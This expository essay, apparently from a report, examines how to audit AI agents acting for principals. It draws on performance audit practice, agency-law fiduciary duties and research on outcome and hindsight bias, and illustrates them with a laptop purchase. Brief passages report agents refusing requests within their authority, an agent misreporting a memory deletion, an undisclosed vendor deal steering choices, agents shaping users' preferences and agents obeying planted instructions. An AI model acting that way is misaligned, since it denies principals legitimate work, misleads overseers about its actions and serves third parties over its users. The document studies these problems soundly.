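| Question | Did the agent keep to the rules? | Did the principal get good value, and could it do better? |
| Source of criteria | Laws, policies, contracts, instructions | Stated aims, good practice, comparable organisations, experts |
| Evidence | Records of actions, matched against rules | Outcomes, comparisons, interviews and records |
| Form of conclusion | Whether the actions complied, with a level of assurance | A reasoned answer to each audit question, often with recommendations |
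| Typical dispute | Whether a rule applied, or whether someone broke it | Whether the criteria were fair and the cause correct |

In practice, the two kinds of audit overlap. A performance audit can include questions about compliance, and compliance auditors sometimes apply broad principles of sound financial management as well as specific rules.

A performance audit also gives readers less certainty. INTOSAI describes its evidence as "more persuasive than conclusive" and rules out a formal opinion like the one auditors give on financial statements, so a board won't get a one-line certificate that its agent decides well. Instead, the auditor gives readers confidence by showing how the evidence, compared with the criteria, leads to the conclusion.

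### What carries over to AI agents

Government performance audits typically examine programmes, such as a school-building scheme or a grant for small businesses. An AI agent may make thousands of small choices for a private principal. Much of the method still applies, but some of it depends on conditions in government that may not exist elsewhere.

A performance audit can handle a large number of decisions. ISSAI 3000 allows activities and systems as subject matter, so an auditor can treat a quarter's purchases as the programme. If there are 10,000 orders, the auditor and the firm can discuss criteria for each type of order, such as equipment above $5,000, rather than for each order. The auditor can then examine a sample.

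A performance audit also suits agents because the audited body doesn't need to have assessed itself first. In a financial audit, the company prepares the accounts and the auditor checks them, whereas in a performance audit the auditor selects the criteria and does the measuring. An auditor could therefore assess how well the laptop firm's agent buys, even though the firm has no statement on this.

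The lack of written aims is a more serious obstacle. A government auditor can often start from a law or strategy, and the rule against questioning the legislature's aims assumes that those aims have been stated. A firm may never have written down how it weighs price against speed, and a person whose agent books holidays is even less likely to have done so. An auditor who supplies the missing aims may judge the agent by the auditor's own preferences. A system-oriented audit partly avoids this problem, but the auditor still can't tell whether a particular purchase served the principal without some account of what the principal wanted.

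Responsibility is also harder to assign. INTOSAI wants auditors to address recommendations to the body with the responsibility and competence to carry them out. The firm can rewrite its agent's instructions, but only the company that trained the model may be able to remove a general tendency to accept first offers. That company may have no part in the audit and no duty to respond. The provider might also replace the model before the auditor returns to check on progress, so that any improvement or decline has nothing to do with the audit.

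National audit offices also have legal mandates and usually publish their reports, which legislatures can use to press ministries for changes. A firm's auditor gets whatever access the firm and its suppliers agree to, and perhaps only the board will read the report. People who use agents for their own shopping are unlikely to commission an audit, though a consumer group or regulator could arrange one for many users.

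A firm can often give its agent the same task again with different instructions, so an auditor could test a suspected cause directly. This isn't possible with a government programme, because a ministry can't run last year's housing policy again with one detail changed. However, the agent may not behave the same way in a test as it did with real suppliers.

### Do audits check the right things?

Performance audits can fail at their own purpose even in government. The best-known critic, the accounting scholar Michael Power, argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that political demands for accountability had created expectations that audits could not easily meet. In his account, internal control systems took on an important public role, and organisations increasingly formalised their work so that auditors could check it. He wrote that audits also imposed their own values on these organisations,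 often with unintended and harmful consequences.

One of Power's examples was performance auditing, which the British call value-for-money auditing. According to a summary of Power's research written for the REF, a national assessment of research at British universities, these audits were supposed to examine outcomes and the effectiveness of policies but tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost-efficiency.

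INTOSAI's own guidance partly supports this criticism. It acknowledges that performance auditors often examine conditions that people think are necessary for effectiveness, such as good management procedures, instead of measuring effectiveness itself. This can be reasonable when outcomes are hard to measure. But an auditor of the laptop firm could spend weeks confirming that it has an agent policy, a named supervisor and a monthly review meeting, and never find out what laptops cost elsewhere.

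Audits can also change what they measure. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes how organisations reshape themselves to be ready for audit, and reviews research on side effects such as gaming performance measures and neglecting goals in favour of procedures. Suppose the laptop firm learns that its auditor will compare prices with the lowest quote. It could tell its agent to minimise the price, and the agent might buy slower machines or spend days collecting quotes to save a few dollars. This might happen faster with an agent than with a purchasing department, because a single change to the instructions affects every later order.

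Power wrote in the British newspaper The Independent in the 1990s that business and the public sector tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight, and did not conclude that organisations should stop auditing. Power objected that Britain had extended a narrow idea of audit too far and let it displace more local, face-to-face kinds of accountability. For the laptops, that kind of accountability could mean the head of purchasing asking the new staff whether their machines were any good.

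Humphrey and Owen's critical but constructive review, *Debating the 'Power' of Audit* (2000), challenged the thesis itself, questioning Power's treatment of what audit means and why it spread. Power later called the term "audit society" imprecise and accepted that the original thesis had not explained how its effects arise inside organisations.

Power also took a more favourable view of auditing in later work, arguing that accounting and auditing are not inherently harmful and can make a value visible and practical when people might otherwise overlook it. The cost of patient care, for example, was only an idea of health economists until accounting turned it into a fact that hospitals could act on. Similarly, if the auditor asks the laptop firm how much extra it would pay for delivery two days sooner, someone may have to decide for the first time, and the agent could then follow that decision.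 INTOSAI likewise considers clarifying criteria one of the contributions a performance audit can make.

The evidence that performance audits improve results is weaker than their popularity suggests. INTOSAI Journal's *Boost the Impact of Your Performance Audits* describes the evidence on impact as ambiguous and reports that some critics see the audits as a hollow ritual or a source of nitpicking. Researchers have rarely measured the effects quantitatively, and some have relied on anecdotes. Put's *The Impact of Performance Auditing* notes that INTOSAI and the United Nations have nonetheless created high expectations of audit offices.

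One common approach is to look at what happens to auditors' recommendations. Torres, Yetano and Pina (2016), in *Are Performance Audits Useful?*, studied whether public bodies in the EU carried them out, and identified two main ways recommendations have an impact. *The role and impact of performance audit*, a study of Lithuania's national audit office from 2011 to 2014, reports that acting on accepted recommendations improved performance. However, a public body that accepts a recommendation may already have been planning to improve, and it might also carry out a recommendation that does no good.

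A firm whose agent places many orders could find out more easily whether an audit helped. If the auditor recommends comparing quotes, the firm could have the agent do so on a random half of its orders for three months. It could then check whether it paid less for equivalent machines on those orders, and whether any savings were worth the extra time.

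## What counts as the principal's real interest?

A trial on half of a firm's orders can show whether comparing quotes saves money, but not whether the firm prefers the savings to quick delivery. To judge whether an agent chose well, an auditor needs an account of what the principal wanted or needed. The table lists six possible accounts, starting with the one closest to the principal's own words.

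| Standard | The agent chose well if its choice... | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | fits the words of the instruction | The instruction |
| Evident purpose | serves the aim that a reasonable reader would see behind the words | The instruction and what the agent knew about the situation |
| Stated preferences | fits what the principal has said they like | Settings, messages and surveys |
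| Inferred preferences | fits the pattern of the principal's past choices | Order history |
| Informed preferences | is what the principal would want if they knew the relevant facts | The facts, and sometimes an interview |
| Welfare | leaves the principal better off, whatever they want | Results such as health, income and debt |

Almost anyone can check a choice against the literal instruction. The standards further down the table catch bad decisions that this check misses, but they leave more to the auditor's judgement.

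### The instruction and its purpose

Suppose the laptop firm's 20 new employees are building inspectors who spend whole days on sites without power sockets. The order mentions this but doesn't ask for long battery life. The agent buys $940 laptops that run for five hours, although another approved supplier offers similar ones for $960 that run for fourteen. The agent followed its literal instructions, because it met the price cap, the deadline and every other limit.

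The agent chose badly, judged by the order's evident purpose. Anyone who read that the laptops were for site inspectors could see that they had to last all day. American law interprets instructions to human agents in much the same way. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of agency law that courts widely follow, agents have authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated.

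In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai describe a principal who tells an agent to spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service charges $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, the agent can reasonably choose UPS.

This standard depends on what the agent knew. If the order hadn't mentioned the inspectors, five hours might have seemed enough. The auditor could still ask whether a competent buyer would have checked who the laptops were for.

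### What people say and what they do

The firm's stated preferences might not help with the battery, because it may have told the agent that it likes light, durable machines without ever thinking about charging. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also points out that people's stated preferences about an experience can depend on when someone asks. It warns against carrying a preference from one context into another. For example, a firm that likes cheap office chairs may not want cheap laptops.

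Past choices can fill such gaps. If the firm's last six orders for inspectors were all for laptops with long battery life, the agent could have inferred what the firm wanted this time. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences".

But people's habits can contradict their goals. Suppose someone tells a household agent that they want to cook at home and save for a deposit on a flat. Every evening the agent offers them a recipe or a takeaway, and they pick the takeaway 80% of the time. One evening they are stuck in a meeting, and the agent orders a takeaway without asking. The order fits their habits but goes against their stated goals.

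AI researchers often infer preferences with a model called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value most:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the value they can expect from it. The number β measures how reliably they choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

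If someone chooses takeaway over cooking 80% of the time, β times the difference in value between takeaway and cooking is ln 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, the person values takeaway 1.39 units more than cooking. But if β is −1, the same choices fit someone who values cooking 1.39 units more and tends to pick whatever they value less. The order history can't rule out this second reading, even though it sounds absurd. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. An auditor therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

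Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and giving more weight to choices they thought about longer. On this view, a meal plan someone wrote on Sunday afternoon would count for more than an order they placed at 8 p.m. after work. This seems reasonable, though they might not have considered how tired they would be on weekdays when they wrote the plan.

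The agent may also have helped to create the habit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and that these preferences form partly while people interact with AI systems. It is then unclear which level should have authority. If alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that shapes what they want. An agent that shows someone pictures of pizza every evening could later cite a long record of pizza orders as evidence of what that person wants. An auditor could compare the person's choices with those they made before they had the agent.

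Sometimes a principal's interests don't determine which option is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe cases in which a person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good, such as a choice between political freedom in one country and material security in another. In such cases, an auditor can't fault the agent for missing the best option, but could check whether it explained the options and left the choice to the principal.

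### Better informed or better off

For the laptops, a good standard is what the principal would want if well informed. If the firm had known about both batteries, it would almost certainly have paid another $20 a machine. The auditor could show the head of purchasing both offers and ask which one the firm would have chosen, although someone who has already heard the inspectors' complaints may overstate how obvious the choice was.

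Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this standard a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learn something, but it doesn't settle what to do when their values drift or they deliberately take up a new way of life, since the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who has never had much money may not ask for things that would improve their life considerably.

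A harder case is a user who tells an agent to borrow $5,000 at 30% interest and put it in an online betting account. The instruction is clear, and the user's past behaviour may support it. The agent could point out that the loan will cost about $1,500 in interest in the first year and that most gamblers lose, but the user may know this and still want to go ahead. Of the six standards, only welfare clearly counts against the loan.

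Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some identify it with pleasant experience, and others with getting what one wants, which leads back to preferences. Others think things such as health and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. An auditor could avoid the disagreement by considering only harms that nearly every theory recognises, such as debts a person can't repay. Even then, an agent that overrides its user's lawful choices about their own money puts its developer's judgement in place of the user's. Many people would reject such an agent, including some who regret their bets.

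Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging general-purpose AI assistants by the standards of a good assistant instead of by the user's preferences alone. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants and helps them make hard choices without deciding for them. It understands that their values can matter more than their latest request. It lets those values change without manipulating them and takes other people into account.

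This approach works fairly well for the first two cases. A good assistant would have asked about the batteries, and would have reminded the person in the meeting of their savings goal before ordering. It gives less guidance on the loan, because respecting the user's choice conflicts with respecting their deeper values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have settled such questions, and think society should decide what makes a good assistant.

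They also accept that simpler preference models can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. An auditor of laptop orders could therefore rely mostly on the firm's purpose and preferences. Those standards are less adequate for an agent that manages someone's finances for years. For either kind of task, the auditor could apply several standards and report where they disagree. The $960 laptop does at least as well as the $940 one on all six standards, so the criticism of the $940 purchase doesn't depend on a contested theory of welfare.

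### The duties of a human agent

Law offers an auditor criteria that people have already tested in disputes over human agents. American agency law treats every agent as a fiduciary, meaning someone who must act in another person's interests. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, explains what the duties of loyalty and care require under the Restatement, along with those of obedience and candour:

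- *Loyalty*, or putting the principal first, means that agents may not profit from their position through a third party, represent the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.
- *Care* means being as competent and diligent as similar agents normally are, and agents who claim special skills have to live up to them.
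- *Obedience* means staying within the authority the principal gave and following lawful instructions.
- *Candour* means making a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that matter to the agent's work. It doesn't cover facts that the agent must keep confidential for someone else, or that the principal doesn't want to know.

In the laptop case, an auditor could check whether anyone paid to influence the choice, whether a competent buyer would have looked at battery life, whether the agent kept to its limits, and whether it told the firm about the $960 offer. In the loan case, the duty of obedience favours carrying out a lawful instruction, while the duty of candour requires the agent to explain the cost first. Under these duties, the law follows the principal's wishes more closely than their welfare.

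An agent can't use the exact words of an instruction as an excuse for serving someone other than the principal. DeMott explains that loyalty is the benchmark for interpreting instructions. If a firm lets a human buyer spend up to $1,000 per laptop, the buyer can't use that limit to justify paying a friend $999 for one worth $700.

The duties of loyalty and care also require different evidence. An agent who secretly takes money from a seller breaches the duty of loyalty even if the principal can't show any harm. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an AI agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. An auditor could report a conflict of interest without knowing about the $425 offer. To show a lack of care, though, the auditor would need to establish what a competent agent would normally do.

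A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under the Restatement, the agent must first disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's decision, and must deal fairly with the principal. The consent must concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. If these rules applied to an AI shopping service, a vague line in its terms about "commercial partners" might not be enough for valid consent.

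### Deciding for people who cannot decide

When patients are too ill to make decisions, doctors and families often have to choose between the patient's wishes and welfare. A surrogate, usually a relative, who follows the substituted judgment standard tries to make the decision the patient would have made, while one who follows the best interests standard chooses what would be best for the patient. American surrogates are generally instructed to use substituted judgment, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007).

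This only works well if surrogates know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then asked their surrogates to predict the answers. One scenario described a patient who had been in a coma for months after a stroke and was unlikely to wake up. The question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

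More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or prolong life, so the figure may not apply to other decisions. The studies also compared surrogates' predictions with what patients said while they could still decide, because nobody can find out what an incapacitated patient wants. Real surrogates might do worse, since they decide while stressed and grieving.

Accuracy varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which it ranged from 57% to 81% across scenarios and another in which it ranged from 17% to 97%. The evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed. The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate if they had discussed treatment with the patient, or if the patient had chosen them. But one of the studies in the dementia review linked earlier discussions with a 29% increase in accuracy. *I Wish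 I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, reports that discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, discussion may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates, relatives who had known the patients for years, with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule used no information about the patients as individuals. It predicted that they would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios the researchers could use were easier.

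An agent could similarly appear to know its principal when it only knows what most people want. In one scenario from a study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been slightly more accurate.

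Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance people achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and surrogates said "yes" so often that chance alone would have produced about 95.1% agreement. Kappa was therefore only about 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. To learn whether a travel agent understands its user, an auditor should look at choices on which people differ, such as aisle or window seats, because avoiding flights with three connections shows very little.

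An AI agent that shops every week has some advantages over a surrogate. It can observe hundreds of choices, learn from corrections, and usually ask the principal directly. Its predictions could easily be more accurate than 68%, but an auditor would have to measure their accuracy rather than assume it from the length of the relationship.

People may also apply a different standard from the one they are supposed to use. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict patients' wishes. Twenty-one supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Two auditors could likewise disagree about the betting loan without realising that one was judging the user's wishes and the other the user's welfare.

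### Writing the duties down first

The user and the provider can avoid this confusion by agreeing on the standard before the agent starts work. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a method for doing this, developed for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. A contract sets out the provider's duties of action, loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, along with a rule on electronic transactions that the parties can't waive. A second file lists the user's spending limits, approved sellers, exclusions and preferences, and specifies how much the agent may do without asking.

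The method turns each duty into observable behaviour. For example, the duty of loyalty becomes "no recommendation influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure". The tester gives the agent both documents and one of 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Seven rule-based checks test for specific behaviour, such as offering the user a chance to confirm a purchase. An AI judge then assesses whether the whole response fits what a fiduciary should do.

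In April 2026, Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model passed the check on confirming transactions in all 47 scenarios. The AI judge passed it in all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In some of the failures, the model was overcautious about its authority and refused requests that fell within it.

The model also passed every applicable check for conflicts of interest, but only three scenarios contained such a conflict. In the others, the check returned "not applicable", which the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Evaluation Methodology* counts as neither a pass nor a failure. Greenwood chose the scenarios by hand and hasn't yet measured how much the AI judge's verdicts vary between runs. The results show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence of how loyal agents are in general.

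The main advantage is that other people can check the verdict. Two auditors with the same contract and preferences file should usually agree on whether an agent exceeded its budget or hid a commission. The provider also can't complain that the auditor invented the criteria afterwards, as it could with the rule about comparing laptop prices.

The drawback of a written contract is that the audit can miss interests nobody wrote down. If the firm's preferences file doesn't mention battery life, the five-hour laptop could pass every rule-based check. The AI judge might still object, but then the verdict would again depend on a judgement about what the firm really wanted. Human agents owe a general duty of loyalty partly because principals can't list everything they care about, and a written contract makes such a list necessary again.

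Whoever writes the contract can make its duties easy to meet. DeMott notes that a principal and an agent may agree to raise or lower the standard of care. An auditor could treat the written duties as a minimum and also ask whether the agent's choice served the evident purpose of the instruction. Reporting the two conclusions separately would let readers see which one involved more judgement.

Few providers have voluntarily accepted even the minimum duties. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted duties of loyalty or care. The terms generally left users with the risk of relying on the AI's output. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers might otherwise lose the legal protection for their communications with clients. Greenwood concludes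 that consumer providers could accept such duties too. A company that builds a shopping agent on another company's model could accept them in its own contract, even if the model's maker does not.

### Does agency law fit AI agents?

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that agency law fits AI agents poorly because it assumes one principal dealing with one agent, whereas several parties shape what an AI agent does. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user writes the request. In the laptop example, the habit of taking the first quote might come from the model's training, the order of the suppliers from the developer's software, and the $1,000 limit from the firm. The firm can see and change only some of these influences.

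They also argue that AI agents can't meet the legal duties. An agent's training and hidden instructions may favour its provider, and it can't reliably distinguish its principal's instructions from text that an outsider planted in a document. It may lack enough information about its own state to report it honestly. In one case, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names from its memory, but it had removed them only from a stored file, and they remained in the current session's text. Agents also miss instructions they should follow and follow some they should refuse.

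The duty of care is also hard to apply to AI agents. Courts can judge a lawyer or a broker against licensing rules, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases, but nothing similar exists yet for AI agents. Cheong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are designed to rank and improve models, and don't establish what conduct is acceptable. The threat of liability also can't deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

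*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument, considers who the legal agent might be when a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers. The AI can't be the author's legal agent because it can't make agreements or own property. It also can't be a subagent, someone the agent appoints to do part of the work, because a subagent must be personally liable and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The only plausible agent is LitAI itself, which would have to take full responsibility for what its AI does.

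Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that applying agency law directly isn't the best approach. They would treat the law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and have engineers build software that meets that specification. For example, a payment system could reject any order above $1,000, whether or not the agent feared being sued. They also want developers to train models to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they consider missing from current computer science.

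The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Cheong and colleagues say that because AI agents have no motives to behave well, a legal duty becomes a design specification that someone must write in advance. Desai and Riedl want to use legal duties as design specifications. They disagree mostly about how much these specifications can achieve. A spending limit is easy to build in, but care and loyalty are harder to specify because they matter most in situations the designers didn't foresee.

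Cheong and colleagues would also divide responsibility among the companies involved, as American law already does for financial advisers and the firms that handle their clients' trades. This would help an auditor decide whom to address. If an agent pays $25 too much because of a seller's deal, the auditor can show that the choice was disloyal without first deciding which company is legally the agent. But the auditor needs to know which company made the deal before recommending a change.

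Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous, because an agent might ignore its provider's safety rules and help with a crime. Human agents don't owe that kind of loyalty either, since they only have to follow lawful instructions. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat every conflict between a provider's rules and a user's wishes as disloyalty. A shopping agent that refuses to buy stolen laptops is protecting other people. It would be disloyal if it hid a cheaper seller because its provider earns a commission from another seller.

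## Should a decision be judged by its result or by how it was made?

An auditor may know exactly what the firm wanted from its laptop order and still find the purchase hard to judge, because the result may have depended on things outside the agent's control. Suppose the firm wants 20 working laptops by the deadline at the lowest total cost. The cheaper supplier charges $16,200 for all 20 but sometimes delivers a week late. A late delivery would cost the firm $15,000, because 20 new employees would sit idle for five working days at $150 a day each. The more expensive supplier charges $18,800 and always delivers on time.

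### Sound choices and lucky ones

Decision analysts distinguish a good decision from a good result. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named their field in the 1960s, said that nobody can judge a decision by its outcome, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering 'decision analysis'*. *The Clarity Test*, published by Strategic Decisions Group, a consultancy Howard co-founded, says any decision should rest on what people want, what they can do and what they know. A decision is good if it makes sense on that basis at the time. Facts that nobody could have known until later don't count for or against it.

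The psychologist Ward Edwards called a decision "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. For the laptops, the odds depend on p, the chance that the cheaper supplier delivers late:

expected cost of the cheaper offer = $16,200 + p × $15,000

The expected cost is the average the firm would pay if it could place the same order many times.

| Risk of delay | Expected cost, cheaper supplier | Cost, punctual supplier | Better choice |
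|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16,200 | $18,800 | Cheaper supplier |
| 10% | $17,700 | $18,800 | Cheaper supplier |
| 17.3% | $18,800 | $18,800 | Neither |
| 25% | $19,950 | $18,800 | Punctual supplier |

The break-even risk is the $2,600 saving divided by the $15,000 cost of a delay, or about 17.3%. Auditors may disagree about the true risk, but they can agree on whether it must be above or below 17.3% for the agent's choice to be right.

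Suppose the risk of late delivery is 10% and the agent chooses the cheaper supplier. If the laptops arrive late, the order will cost $31,200 in all, $12,400 more than the punctual supplier would have charged. The head of purchasing may well be angry, but the agent should make the same choice next time unless the firm has learned something new about the supplier.

This assumes that the firm cares only about average cost. A small firm that couldn't absorb a $31,200 bill might reasonably pay an extra $1,100 on average to avoid the risk, much as people buy insurance. The auditor therefore needs to know how much risk the firm accepts before judging the decision by its expected cost.

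A careless agent can also get a good result. The agent in the original example took the first quote, $18,800, without looking at the cheaper offer. If the risk of delay was 10%, this was the worse choice. But if a strike then held up all of the cheaper supplier's deliveries, the firm would have avoided a $31,200 bill because its agent hadn't compared prices. If the risk was 25%, the agent made the better choice by accident. An auditor who looked only at which supplier it chose would find nothing to criticise, and the firm would go on overpaying whenever the cheaper supplier was reliable.

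Christopher Columbus was lucky in a similar way. Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* describes how Columbus sailed west for the Far East, wrongly believing that the earth was much smaller than it is. An unknown continent lay in the way, and he returned to Spain famous. Whether he decided well depends on what he could have known about the size of the earth before he sailed, not on his later fame.

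An agent also has to decide how much to find out before it buys. If it had a perfectly reliable forecast of whether the cheaper supplier would be late, then at a 10% risk of lateness the firm would pay $16,200 nine times out of ten and $18,800 the other time, for an average of $16,460. That is $1,240 less than the $17,700 it would expect to pay without one, so research into the delivery risk is worth at most $1,240 on this order. An auditor could fault the agent for not sending a two-line email about the supplier's recent deliveries, but not for not commissioning a $3,000 investigation.

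### How knowing the result changes the verdict

Most people who judge a decision already know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome affects people's judgement even when they have all the information the decision-maker had. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided that a 55-year-old man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

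Across all the matched cases, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and lower 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, often because they remembered their earlier answer. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated decisions higher on average after a success.

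Doctors might know something about a patient that the written case leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An auditor who learns how the rejected supplier's other deliveries went that week could be swayed in the same way.

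Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to a firm's decision about whether to keep using an agent. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for every red card. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck had few red cards, but not after a red one. The students nonetheless tended to trust a classmate who had won more than one who had lost. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

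The original medical experiment was small, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated its bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one result. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most of these people, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought that results should count. Even the 44 who disagreed rated the decision higher after a success. An auditor who reports that a purchase was a sound decision but ended badly may therefore have to explain the distinction to a board that doesn't accept it.

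Knowing the outcome can sway professional reviewers too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists didn't know the study's purpose and saw a mixture of original and altered cases. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

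When the injury in a case was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points, and when it was changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. Some of the shift may have been reasonable, since a severe injury could suggest a mistake that the case summary omitted. But a shift this large is worrying for anyone who plans to have experts review an agent's decisions by professional instinct. Written criteria might reduce the effect, though this study didn't test them.

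Knowing the result can also distort an auditor's estimate of the risk. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. People read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some readers learned beforehand which outcome had supposedly occurred. Those who hadn't been told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across all the events, people rated an outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely on average if they believed it had happened.

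Fischhoff then told other readers the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Knowing the outcome also changed which details seemed important. Readers who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats.

A shift of this size could reverse an auditor's verdict on the laptop order. Suppose the auditor would have put the risk of delay at 10% before the order, which makes the cheaper supplier the right choice. If the auditor knows that the laptops arrived late, and hindsight adds 10.8 percentage points, the estimate rises to about 21%, above the break-even risk of 17.3%. The auditor would then criticise the agent for a sound decision and believe that anyone could have seen the delay coming.

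Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success with 890 people and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the 21% is only an illustration.

Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the problem isn't enough to prevent it. They suggested that when a decision turns out badly, reviewers go back over it from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. As a stronger precaution, an auditor could ask someone who doesn't know the result to write down an estimate of the risk. This is difficult if the whole office has heard about the late laptops, but easy with an outside reviewer whose file stops at the moment of purchase.

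### The rule for trustees

American courts apply a similar principle to trustees. The prudent investor rule requires trustees, who manage money or property for other people, to invest as a prudent person would. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Reviewing compliance* (1995) requires courts to decide whether a trustee met this standard in light of the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision, "and not by hindsight". The official comment explains that trustees do not guarantee good results, and that some of their decisions will inevitably turn out badly.

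Nearly every state has a version of the uniform act that contains this rule, according to Financial History's *The Overlooked Obligation to Evaluate Return on Investment Fees* (2024). If a trustee puts a small part of a trust into a well-regarded company that later collapses because of a hidden fraud, the loss alone doesn't make the investment imprudent. A trustee who puts the whole trust into one stock may have been imprudent even if the stock doubles in value.

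The rule doesn't obviously excuse an agent that never looked for a cheaper laptop. The statute refers to the facts that existed at the time, including those the trustee didn't know. The $810 offer existed when the agent bought, and a competent buyer could have found it with one email. A strike that began the following day would not count against the agent, because it had not happened when the agent bought.

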